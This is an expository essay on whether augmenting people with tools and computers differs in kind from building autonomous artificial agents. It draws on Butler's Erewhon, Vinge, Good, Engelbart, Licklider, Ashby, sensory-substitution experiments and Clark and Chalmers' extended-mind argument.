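# Human augmentation through tools and computers, and whether it differs in kind from building separate artificial agents

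## The question, and the routes to greater intelligence

Human augmentation means using tools, methods or devices to extend what a person can perceive, remember, work out or do. Examples include spectacles, writing, pocket calculators and search engines. A separate agent is an artificial system that pursues goals over many steps and keeps working without a person taking part. For example, a chart augments a ship's navigator, while a ship that plots its own course and steers itself with nobody on watch is close to being a separate agent.

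Some thinkers expect greater-than-human intelligence to come from augmentation, through small additions to individuals or to civilisation as a whole. They see the self-steering ship as the latest of many aids to people who want to cross the sea. Others hold that a system that works without a person is a different kind of thing, with its own speed, way of growing and possibly goals.

### Butler's two authors

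Both positions were in print long before electronic computers existed. Samuel Butler gave them to two imaginary writers in *The Book of the Machines*, part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator discovers a hidden country whose people destroyed most of their machinery long ago, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it.

The treatise warns that machines could become a successor species. It argues that they evolve much as animals do but far faster, and that the steam engine already oils itself and regulates its own power. It grants that a machine "shows badly in a dilemma", or copes poorly with emergencies, but attributes this to the youth of the species. It gives little weight to the engine driver's freedom to stop the train, because the driver stops where orders or obstructions dictate and works in return for food and warmth, as the engine does. It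 predicts that people will hardly notice their loss of control, because it will come gradually and bring them better food and cheaper clothes. The treatise considers it already hard to back out, since the population depends on steam and would fall into anarchy without it, but still urges the country to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years.

In a serious reply, a second writer argues that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs" and man is a "machinate mammal", an animal that keeps some of its limbs detached from its body. He counts a spade as an extension of the forearm, an umbrella as an organ for wet weather, and a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. A man's memory "goes in his pocket-book". On this view machines are not a rival species, because every invention enlarges the human body. The second writer's one worry is that machines will even out people's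 powers until the weak survive as easily as the strong, and the body dwindles to a useless remnant. The Erewhonians side with the first author and destroy the inventions of the previous 271 years.

Butler had already argued each side in a New Zealand newspaper. In an 1863 letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", he demanded war to the death against machines. In an 1865 article, "Lucubratio Ebria", he called it a mistake "to consider the machines as identities". Both pieces are reprinted in the collection *Canterbury Pieces*, and their joking tone makes it hard to know which one Butler believed. However, he wrote in the revised edition of *Erewhon* that the view of machines behind the reply had led him to a later theory, which he thought sound.

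Henry Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, reads the reply as an accusation of category mistake. On this reading, the first author worries that machines will encroach on human territory, when machines have made up that territory all along. The accusation has some force, but the first author had already conceded most of the facts behind it. The first author, who opposes machines, even calls man's soul "a machine-made thing", as a 2014 essay on the website Critical Posthumanism notes. So the two largely agree on how much people depend on machines, but disagree about whether things so entangled with people can still develop along a line of their own.

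The limb theory also, oddly, counts some agents as limbs. The second writer's list of a prosperous man's limbs ends with a carriage, two horses and a coachman, and the horses and coachman have wills of their own. In the 1865 article, a rich traveller adds part of a steamship to his identity, although other people sail it. If a coachman can be a limb, then something can be part of a person's extended body and still be an agent, so calling a machine a limb does not show that it will obey.

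### Four routes and one definition

Butler's writers argued mostly about muscle. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked the corresponding question about intellect, and listed four ways in which technology might take it beyond the human level:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity
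- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one could reasonably regard the users as superhumanly intelligent
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect

Of Vinge's routes, only the one in which a computer itself becomes "awake" does not involve people. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification (IA), to contrast them with artificial intelligence, and thought IA was probably the easier route. He believed it was already under way, often without its developers recognising it, and that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the day. Vinge expected one of the routes to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

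Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, revised the list by moving biology under IA and replacing it with fine-grained distributed systems, meaning sensors and small processors spread through everyday objects. The talk also matched the routes to books and papers. It placed Gregory Stock's *Metaman* under the network route. "Metaman" is Stock's name for humanity and its technology taken together as one living superorganism. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, added that developments along the routes run concurrently and interact. The routes are therefore poor categories for particular inventions, since the same route-planning program can advise a navigator or run a ship.

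For artificial intelligence alone, Vinge used the definition of an ultraintelligent machine from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good: one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion".

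Good defines ultraintelligence by comparison with a single person and leaves open what aids that person may use. A machine might outdo every navigator who works from memory and still lose to one with good software, and it is not obvious whether Good would have called that machine ultraintelligent. The definition also sets a level of ability without requiring the machine to act on its own. A program that only answered questions when asked could in principle meet the standard, while a self-steering ship could work alone for weeks and fall far short of it. Arguments about artificial intelligence often confuse how capable a system is with how independently it acts.

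Good seems to have hoped for something like a helper, since he held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

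### Tools, agents and where an addition sits

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1963) defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purpose and find solutions. This includes understanding a problem faster or better, and solving problems the person previously could not. Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: physical artifacts, language, methods, and training in the use of the other three. A navigator, for example, uses a chart, a vocabulary of bearings and headings, a procedure for fixing the ship's position, and years of practice. In this sense, anyone who functions well in a modern society is already augmented.

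Engelbart divided a person's repertory of processes by what carries them out. Some run entirely within the person, like mental arithmetic. Some run in an artifact without human intervention, like the ticking of a ship's clock. The rest combine the two, like plotting a position on a chart. An artifact that runs unattended can thus still be part of a person's system. Engelbart called the planning, selecting and supervising that govern the whole repertory the executive capability, and he traced it to such things as habit, strategy and intuition.

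One way to distinguish a tool from an agent is by who chooses the next step and judges when the job is finished. A person does this when using a tool, whereas an agent does much of it itself. The distinction is not always sharp. An autopilot that holds a heading makes small corrections on its own, but it does not choose the destination or decide to turn back, so it is closer to a tool.

Additions differ in how much of the work they do and in whether they sit outside the body, inside it, or apart from any person. A navigator's chart and a satellite receiver both sit outside the body. With the chart, the navigator measures the bearings of two or three landmarks, draws the lines and finds the ship where they cross. The receiver works out the position itself from the arrival times of radio signals, usually from four or more satellites, and the navigator only has to look at a dot on a screen.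 People who use either one are functional cyborgs, a term for people whose technology stays outside the body.

Now suppose an implant sent the same position straight to the navigator's brain, so that she knew where the ship was the way she knows where her hand is. The device would be inside her body, and the connection would be quicker and perhaps less distracting. But the device would still find the position and the navigator would still set the course, just as they did with the receiver on the bridge.

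Finally, the owner does without a navigator. A person enters the name of a port, and the ship plots a course, avoids other traffic and replans when the weather turns. While it does this, the system operates separately from any person, although a person chose the port and will collect the freight.

Location alone settles rather little. A navigator does much less work with a receiver than with a chart, though both are outside her body, and moving the receiver from the bridge into her skull would spare her hardly any more. The self-steering ship's software could also run for years beside a navigator who checked its decisions. If the owner then dismissed her, the software would go from being outside a person to being apart from any person, with no change to its code. Butler's second writer would presumably call the ship a limb of its owner, like the coachman.

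### What a difference in kind would be

A difference in kind is one that more of the same would not produce. For example, more soundings improve a chart, but no number of them will enable it to steer a ship. The phrase is applied to two different comparisons. The first is between machines and living people. Butler's first author thought that difference "rather of degree than of kind", and was alarmed because, if no gulf divides engines from animals, engines may one day manage without us. The second is between a person with aids and an agent without a person. Someone can think that minds and machines differ only in degree and still think that an aided navigator and a self-steering ship differ in kind. Believers in augmentation and their critics disagree about this second comparison.

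A gradual path from augmentation to separate agents also doesn't settle whether the two differ in kind. The navigator's part in the work might shrink over decades from nearly all of it to a tenth, then a hundredth, then nothing, and the last small step could have larger effects than all the earlier ones, depending on what one measures. Four questions reduce the dispute to things people can check.

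Does improvement still depend on the speed of human thought? Suppose that each new version of a navigation system takes ten weeks of engineers' thinking and then ten weeks of computation. Computers a thousand times faster would cut the cycle from twenty weeks to slightly over ten, and no further gain in computing speed could bring it below ten. If machines also did the thinking, and it sped up by the same factor, the whole cycle would take between three and four hours. The human share is the part of a task that a person still has to do at human speed, and the task can't take less time than that part does. Butler noticed a version of this in 1863, when he wrote that machines would depend on people to continue their species until they developed reproductive organs of their own.

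Whether the person still adds to the result is a separate question. Answering it requires comparing the navigator and ship together with the ship alone, on the same voyages. Comparing an aided navigator with an unaided one isn't enough, because the aid may be doing everything. If the pair does better than the ship alone, the navigator contributes something. If the ship does equally well alone, she adds nothing, and if it does better alone, she makes the result worse. Vinge proposed a similar test in 1993, when chess programs could already beat almost everybody. He suggested letting teams of people and computers into some tournaments to see whether a person could use the program's power to get an even better result.

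The person's own ability may or may not grow. One way to find out is to take the receiver away. A navigator who has spent years watching a dot may know the coast in much less detail than one who has spent years plotting on charts. Someone who counts the receiver as part of the navigator will object that removing it is like tying her hand behind her back. Her ability with the receiver can improve while her ability without it declines. Butler's second writer was confident in extra limbs, but he feared that the original ones would decline in this way.

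Another question is whether the goals still come from the person. Vinge relayed the science-fiction writer David Brin's picture of computers adding something like a new layer to the brain's cortex while the organic part keeps supplying desires and aims. An owner who names a port has supplied an incomplete aim, because it doesn't settle how much danger the ship should accept in a storm to arrive on time, or whether it should turn aside for a distress call that will delay it by a day. The ship will do one thing or the other even if the owner hasn't thought about it. Its choice may reflect the owner's wishes or the manufacturer's interests, or it may be an accident of how engineers built the system. A simpler device can raise the same problem if its maker profits from steering users somewhere they had not meant to go.

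The answers to these questions can differ. A ship that needs no navigator might still do exactly what its owner wants, and a navigator whose chart skills have declined might still catch mistakes that the ship would miss. Someone could consistently hold that augmented humans and separate agents differ in kind in how fast they improve, but only in degree in whose purposes the machine serves.

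## The view that people and their tools already form one thinking system

The case for augmentation usually starts with things people already use. A scientist without paper, reference books or a technical vocabulary would solve far fewer problems, so some of what we call the scientist's intelligence seems to depend on them. On this view, a computer is one more addition to a system that people have been building for thousands of years. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, several writers worked out how further additions could raise intelligence, though they disagreed about how long people would remain part of the system.

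### Intelligence as selection

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wanted to do for the intellect what the steam engine had done for muscle. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he pointed out that intelligence tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought that waiting for a genius to solve society's problems was as misguided as a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. A workman of the 1950s could command a thousand horsepower with muscles that supplied about a tenth of one. At the same ratio, an intelligence amplifier would give its user an IQ of a million.

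That figure is hard to take literally, but Ashby had a definite mechanism in mind. He treated solving a problem as picking the right answer out of all the possible ones. Producing candidates is easy. He calculated that if one reads the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a binary code, the code from each cubic centimetre of air contains the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. It contains false variations just as often. Similarly, a child who doodles equations at random will write fewer after learning some mathematics, because the child now knows which ones to leave out.

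Ashby argued that a machine can select better than its designer, despite the objection that it can select only what it was built to select. He replied that a medieval engineer could have made the same objection about power. A stoker shovels coal into a furnace, and the burning coal turns every wheel in the factory. Both stages conserve energy, but the second involves far more of it. Selection can also happen in two stages, as when a gardener chooses a sieve and the sieve then picks out the stones.

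Ashby measured the gain in bits. Picking one item out of N takes log₂N bits, so a choice between two items takes one bit. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green. His one-bit choice determines which of the directory's 50,000 numbers his secretary then finds, and that is a selection of log₂50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

To apply this to a whole economy, a person would first name target conditions, which for Ashby were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. They would then connect the economy to a machine that would keep sending in random changes and could come to rest only when those conditions held. Ashby's Homeostat worked this way on a small scale. It had four interacting boxes of components, each with a needle, and a table of random numbers supplied about 300,000 combinations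 of settings. If a bystander disturbed the connections, the machine tried one combination after another until it reached one that made all four needles stable at the centre again, which its designer had not worked out beforehand.

Blind search of this kind is hopeless for large systems. A system with a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible settings, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing one a second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long. Much faster computers would hardly help. But if each part can be set independently, the search needs only 100 × 1,000 trials, which would take a little over a day. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would often break up into nearly independent parts, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. A searcher can also save time by using a model, as Le Verrier and Adams did when they located Neptune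 with pencil and paper.

Ashby showed how a system could be more selective than the person who set it up. It is less clear that he showed people can be amplified, because his machine selects "without further reference to the designer". The person supplies the aim and then takes no further part, as the shipowner does after naming a port. Two of his everyday examples of amplifiers, the secretary and a company's personnel manager, are people with wills of their own, like Butler's coachman. His three conditions also leave out a great deal, since an economy could meet all of them while its people were miserable in ways nobody had thought to list.

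### A log of one man's thinking

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted the person to stay involved throughout. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) explained that he could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so he recorded his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, took hours, but he saw the answer as soon as the graph was finished. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he had to calculate for several hours because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

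This is a sample of one, and Licklider called it inadequate. He also had to keep a rougher log than he had planned, because keeping records turned out to be the main thing he did. If a computer had done the 85 per cent instantly and he had otherwise carried on as before, he would have finished the same work about 6.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15). A better computer would not have increased that speed, because the remaining 15 per cent was the human share. This may understate what he stood to gain. He noticed that "to an embarrassingly great extent" he chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it involved, so with a computer he might have taken on different problems.

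Licklider divided the work accordingly. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, decide what counts as a good answer and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations the program had no routine for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and make simple evaluations of possible courses of action. He expected it to play a clearly secondary role in recognising patterns and relevance, which is the part of his list that has proved least accurate.

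Licklider called the arrangement symbiosis, after the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The larva feeds inside the fig, and neither species can live without the other. He thought this differed from a "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from J. D. North, because a person with mechanical extensions is still the only organism present. He also described the reverse case, in which people stay in a largely automatic system to do whatever engineers have failed to automate. He suggested that North might call such systems "humanly extended machines", and thought some large military and information systems already fit the description. A symbiosis could presumably turn into one of these gradually, as the people in it were left with fewer jobs to do.

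In 1960 a programmer had to specify every step a computer should take, whereas a person instructing another person usually just states a goal. Licklider hoped that computers would learn to accept goals too, because people think more easily in those terms. But a computer that works out its own steps toward a goal has much of what separates an agent from a tool.

Licklider saw augmentation as a valuable interim before separate machines took over. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and wrote that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much militarily significant thinking by themselves. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis between people and computers, which left fifteen to use it, though he added that the period might be ten years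 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

### Engelbart's system of person and means

Licklider wrote that no true man-computer symbiosis existed yet, but Engelbart (1962) argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the research report that preceded his 1963 chapter, that people had always worked as parts of larger systems. He called the basic unit the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. In his account, a mind can take only small steps, so people use language, artifacts, methodology and training to break complex problems into pieces small enough to handle.

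The pieces fit together in a hierarchy. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up a letter of the alphabet, and letters go into a memo. Writing the memo may be one step in organising a committee. People can plan and compose a short memo in their heads. For a long one they need paper, successive drafts and a method for revising them, so even the planning involves artifacts.

Engelbart used the hierarchy to explain how a small invention could have large effects. He imagined an electric typewriter with a pencil-like stylus attached. When the writer runs the stylus along a line of typing, the machine types the line again, roughly what computer users now call copy and paste. A writer could then put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. Because new drafts would take less effort, the writer could also follow more complicated trains of thought and keep more elaborate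 files, and those habits would make further changes worthwhile. The effects spread up the hierarchy to any task that uses writing, and down it when a new way of working makes a previously unused minor skill useful. Gradualists need something like this mechanism, since otherwise it's hard to see how a series of small conveniences could add up to a different level of intelligence.

Engelbart concluded that a system's intelligence comes from the way its parts are organised. He analysed a computer level by level, from the program's overall behaviour down through statements in a programming language, basic machine commands, storage and arithmetic units, logic circuits and transistors, and found no component at any level that contains the intelligence. He thought the same was true of nerve cells in a brain. If so, a person and good tools, organised together, can form a more intelligent system,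 although the person's native intelligence stays the same. On this basis he accepted the term "intelligence amplification", which he traced to Ashby and had at first rejected. He added that in a real sense the development of "artificial intelligence" had been under way for centuries. His argument did not need the stronger thesis of the extended mind, that some tools are literally parts of a person's mind.

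The report sets out this history as four stages in the growth of individual intellect:

1. People handle concepts without symbols. Someone lets a door swing shut, pictures the next person carrying hot coffee and sticky pastries, and reaches back to catch the door.
2. People handle symbols in their heads. A shepherd with 27 sheep remembers the number and counts, instead of remembering what each sheep looks like.
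3. People handle symbols outside their heads, with a stick and sand or a pencil and paper.
4. Machines rearrange, store and transform the symbols in front of a person, very quickly and in response to brief instructions.

Engelbart gave the example of an architect designing a house on a computer screen. The architect asks whether glare from the windows could blind drivers on the road above, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He thought most uses of the fourth stage would be harder to foresee than this, just as someone at the second stage could not have predicted long division or the bar graph.

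The step from the third stage to the fourth matters only if the means of handling symbols affects how people think. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart proposed that the physical means of handling symbols shapes both language and thinking. Since it is difficult to test a tool that nobody has invented, he made an existing one worse by fastening a pencil to a brick. The brick made writing slower and less precise. Anyone who wanted to hurry had to write larger, and writing a short passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. Engelbart reasoned that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records, and so developed different commerce and government. Fewer people would have bothered to write out long calculations or careful arguments.

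The brick test measured only handwriting. Nobody compared the reasoning of people who had written with bricks for a year with that of people who had used pencils, and Engelbart claimed little for the test beyond intuitive support. Still, the writers produced less with the brick even though they knew just as much, so an ability that people think of as their own depended partly on the weight of the pencil.

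Engelbart also hoped to use each gain in effectiveness to help produce the next. All of this assumes that a person stays at the top of the hierarchy. The system exists to develop that person's understanding and pursue their goals, and Engelbart placed its work under human "motivation, purpose, and will". The framework gives little guidance about a system in which the artifact has taken over the planning and supervising.

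### Additions to the rest of the body

In *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* (1997), published in the online magazine *Extropy*, the futurist Alexander Chislenko applied similar reasoning to the whole body. He counted anything intentionally designed as technology, including language and other learned skills, and grouped the things people add to themselves by function.

| Function | What it does | Some of Chislenko's examples |
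|---|---|---|
| Effectors | Change the surroundings | Sticks, spears, mills, mousetraps, software agents |
| Sensors | Report on the body or the outside world | Thermometers, television, telephones |
| Stores | Keep materials, energy or information | Spare food, money, marks on trees, books |
| Transports | Move objects, signals or meaning | Vehicles, communication networks, search engines |

Chislenko coined the term "functional cyborg", which he shortened to "fyborg". He thought that what an addition to a person does matters more than where it sits. A lecturer's notes, for instance, serve as memory even though they lie on the desk. He expected most additions to stay outside the skin for some time because the body has no convenient sockets for implants, a person who carried every useful device everywhere would be clumsy, and people can improve a separate tool without waiting for the body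 to evolve.

Chislenko also thought that, for each function, tools had come to do more over time and need less attention. He considered even a mousetrap an independent decision-making agent, because it carries out its owner's logic while the owner is asleep. In transport, he thought, tools already exchanged goods and information largely among themselves, with people at best overseeing them. At an advanced stage, people might serve as "semantic sensors", judging what things mean and are worth while machines organise the flow of knowledge. This would be a strange outcome for a functional cyborg, because the person who began with a set of sensors would become a sensor in another system, rather like the staff of Licklider's humanly extended machines.

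### Experiments with added senses

Sensors are a fairly direct way to test the claim that a person and a device can work as one system. The user might come to perceive the world partly through the device, or might still have to read it as an instrument.

*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reports results from a machine that turned pictures into touch. The team, which included the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita, connected a television camera to 400 small vibrators in the back of a dental chair, arranged in a square about ten inches across. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright. The team tested 25 people who had been blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people in blindfolds.

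The results depended heavily on who controlled the camera. When it stayed still and nobody corrected their mistakes, people telling a circle from a square or a triangle were close to guessing even after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60 per cent correct after 54 trials. When they could also sweep the camera over the shapes, they got every answer right in their third block of 18 trials, each in a second or less. Seven people blind from birth, each with over 40 hours of practice, learned to recognise about 25 objects, including a coffee cup and a telephone. A new object could take fifteen minutes at first, but often took less than ten seconds by the fifth attempt.

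Controlling the camera also changed what people felt. They described sensations on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. One blind psychologist had taught students for years that an object takes up more of the visual field as it comes closer, but first experienced this in the chair.

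That is good evidence that people can perceive through a device outside the body, though the device was a poor substitute for eyes. When people had to say which way a checkerboard tilted, experienced blind users were right 83 per cent of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average, while sighted people looking at a screen were right 97 per cent of the time and took 2.8 seconds. White and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy mostly to the coarse display, and much of the delay to the wheels that users had to turn to aim the camera. Decades later, in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, Bach-y-Rita still held that "We see with our brain, not our eyes", but acknowledged that practical use had been slow to follow.

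Whereas the chair replaced a missing sense, Nagel, Carl and colleagues (2005) tried to add a new one in *Beyond sensory substitution*. Adults wore a belt that read a magnetic compass and signalled direction by vibrating against the waist. The researchers found that after six weeks of training, the wearers used the signal and performed better with it, but their performance became variable when the signal conflicted with their other senses. The signal also interacted with nystagmus, the reflex eye movements driven by the balance organs, so it affected more than conscious decisions. Half of the wearers reported that the quality of their sensory experience had changed. In *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation*, people who wore a similar belt for seven weeks reported that the vibration gradually turned into a kind of spatial information, and they adopted new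 ways of navigating.

Reports of altered experience are hard to check. Schumann and O’Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, found an effect that relies less on such reports. They gave people the direction of north as a sound that behaved like a distant source when the head turned. In short training sessions, the signal exaggerated or understated how far the person had rotated. Afterwards, people felt their turns as larger or smaller than before, even with the signal switched off. The device had altered a sense that people use without it, and in this case had made that sense less accurate, so close integration is not a benefit in itself.

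The experiments support the claim that people and devices can form one system for perceiving, but they offer less support for the hope that such systems will be far more intelligent. A compass belt is closely joined to its wearer but indicates only which way is north, while a satellite receiver does far more of the navigator's work and is hardly joined to her at all.

### Whether augmentation was the easier road

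In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the conference version of his essay on the four routes, Vinge (1993) gave the best-known reason for expecting augmentation to reach superhuman intelligence first. He thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely "a much easier road" than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making human beings. A builder of artificial minds would have to find out what people are and then reproduce all of it in machines, while a builder of aids could start with a working person and add to their abilities.

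Vinge offered a precedent that he called conjectural: the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. If so, the adjunct thrived and its host did not, so the precedent is not obviously encouraging for people, who would be the host in this comparison. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would also be safer, but admitted that he could not show it. One of his reviewers warned that amplified individuals could form a sinister elite, and Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from predators and competitors.

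As of December 2026, Vinge's forecast that augmenting people would be easier than building separate artificial intelligence looks wrong. Artificial systems working alone now match or exceed leading human experts at a good deal of mathematics and programming, and much of what people can newly do with their computers depends on those same systems. The workstation in Vinge's example could now probably do as well on most written intelligence tests without the person with a doctorate.

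The most likely reason is that AI developers never had to find out "what we really are". They trained large neural networks on text and other records that people had produced, and then on tasks with checkable answers, without first understanding how a brain thinks. In a sense this supports Vinge's premise, because the developers built on problems that humans had already solved. But they took the solutions from what people had written down, and didn't need a living person as part of the machine. Vinge had suggested that people could use their intuition to help computers with hill climbing, which means searching for the best point in a space of many dimensions by repeatedly moving to a better one. Developers train neural networks by a search of this general kind, often over billions of dimensions, but no person guides the individual steps.

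Augmentation also advanced in the meantime. Vinge asked for ways to reach a network without sitting in front of a computer, and most adults now carry a networked computer in a pocket. He also expected AI research to feed into intelligence amplification (IA), and a person with a capable AI assistant can do things that no unaided person can. A defender of IA as the easier road could fairly say that such a person has reached greater-than-human intelligence by Vinge's third route, an intimate interface between human and computer. But the assistant came out of AI research, and it can also run without the person.

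## The argument that the mind itself extends into tools

Engelbart's argument didn't depend on tools being part of a person's mind, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are. If they are right, and if AI assistants are among those tools, a person who starts using an assistant expands her own mind rather than just getting outside help.

Three claims about tools and the mind are easily confused. The weakest is that tools help people think, which nobody disputes. A stronger claim is that using a tool can itself be part of thinking, so that when a navigator draws bearing lines on a chart, the drawing is as much a part of her reasoning as what happens in her brain. The strongest is that a tool can hold a person's beliefs. On this view, a navigator can believe that a harbour is six metres deep because the figure is in her logbook, even when the logbook is shut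 and she is thinking about something else. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued first that thinking can take place partly in tools and then that beliefs can too.

### Rotating shapes

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player turns them to fit into gaps. Clark and Chalmers compared three ways of judging whether a shape will fit. The player can picture it turning, or press a button that turns it on the screen. At some future date, she could also use a brain implant that does the turning as fast as the game does. The argument runs as follows:

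1. Picturing the rotation is thinking.
2. Using the implant would be thinking too.
3. The button does the same job as the implant, by the same sort of computation, and differs only in being outside the head.
4. Being outside the head can't by itself justify different treatment, because whether that matters is the point in dispute.
5. So turning the shape with the button, in order to judge the fit, is also part of thinking.

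The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that real players often use the button to turn a shape to find out whether it fits, and not just to put it in position. They calculated that a quarter turn on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while the same turn in the head takes about 1,000.

Clark and Chalmers used such cases to support a general rule, which Clark later called the parity principle. Under this rule, a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would accept it as such without hesitation were it to happen inside the head.

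The rule depends on how people react to the imagined inner case. Someone who regards the implant as a fast gadget inside a skull will reject step 2. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark tried to strengthen that step by imagining a Martian born with the same machinery. It would be odd to deny that the Martian turns shapes in its mind. The example seems persuasive for a task as simple as turning a shape, though people may react differently to a device that does more.

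Another possible objection is that people take their brains everywhere but not their games consoles. Clark and Chalmers saw some merit in this objection, but took it to show that the connection between a person and a tool must be reliable. An engineer who always carries a slide rule on his belt has a reliable connection to it. The brain also loses some of its own abilities temporarily when a person is asleep or drunk.

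### Otto's notebook

To show that beliefs can extend as well, Clark and Chalmers described two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, where he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks there too.

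We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. That stored belief and her wish to see the exhibition explain why she went. Otto's notebook entry and his own wish to see the exhibition explain his walk in the same way. If information counts as a belief because of how it guides reasoning and action, then Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook. Clark and Chalmers added a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men differ in what they believe, and the difference is in their notebooks.

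According to Clark, the most common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the museum's location once he had read it. But one could describe Inga in the same roundabout way, as believing that her memory held the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it without thinking too.

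Clark and Chalmers conceded that the ordinary use of "belief" might not cover Otto's case, but they argued that it should, because the wider notion is more useful in explaining what people do. So the dispute is partly about which concept to adopt, and no discovery about Otto's brain would settle it. Clark and Chalmers also allowed that conscious experience might depend entirely on what happens in the head.

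Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case:

- Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark left it out of his later list.

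### Coupled to a process, or part of it

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that being coupled to a thinking process does not make something part of that process. Similarly, a ship's engine may depend on a steady flow of seawater to cool it, but the sea is not part of the engine. Adams and Aizawa accepted that thinking could extend outside the head in some possible creature, but denied that it does in humans.

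According to Clark, Adams and Aizawa gave two reasons for not counting the notebook as part of the mind. One was that ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on what they stand for, whereas thoughts do not get their meaning from convention. Clark replied that people also think with conventional symbols in their heads, for example when they picture the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. Adams and Aizawa conceded that it was unclear to what extent every part of a thinking process must have meaning of its own.

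Adams and Aizawa's other reason was that science groups things by their underlying causes. Human memory shows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. They put the chance of finding similar regularities across notebooks, photograph albums and tattoos at "slim to none". Clark thought this was a question for research. He also suspected that the brain's own processes differ from one another about as much as they differ from processes that run through a notebook. In his view, stored information plays the same role in guiding what Otto and Inga do next.

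Adams and Aizawa seem to be right that coupling alone proves little, but the argument about Otto is also that his notebook does what a memory does. A critic who accepts this has to explain why playing that role isn't enough to make the notebook part of his mind. The points about meaning and causes don't quite explain it, though Clark's replies don't establish that the role is enough either.

Robert Rupert, another philosopher, prefers to say that thinking is embedded in its surroundings. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that both camps agree the surroundings matter, but only believers in the extended mind count some of them as parts of the mind. On the embedded view, a navigator may need a chart to fix her position, but all the thinking happens in her while she looks at the chart and marks it. It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between the two views, because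 both predict that she will do worse without the chart. Clark and Chalmers appealed to simplicity, arguing that an account of Otto's life that mentions the notebook at every turn takes "one step too many". A defender of the embedded view can answer that psychology has to explain how people read notebooks anyway.

Kim Sterelny raised a more practical difficulty. The parts of a brain evolved to cooperate, but a notebook sits in a public space where other people may lie, forge and sabotage, so people have learned to check what reaches them from outside. Clark replied that they often don't check. Viewers of a film clip can miss large changes to a scene while they attend to something else. He took this as a sign that the brain treats the visible world as a reliable store. On his view, if Otto began to suspect that someone was altering his notebook, and became cautious, the notebook would stop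 being part of his mind.

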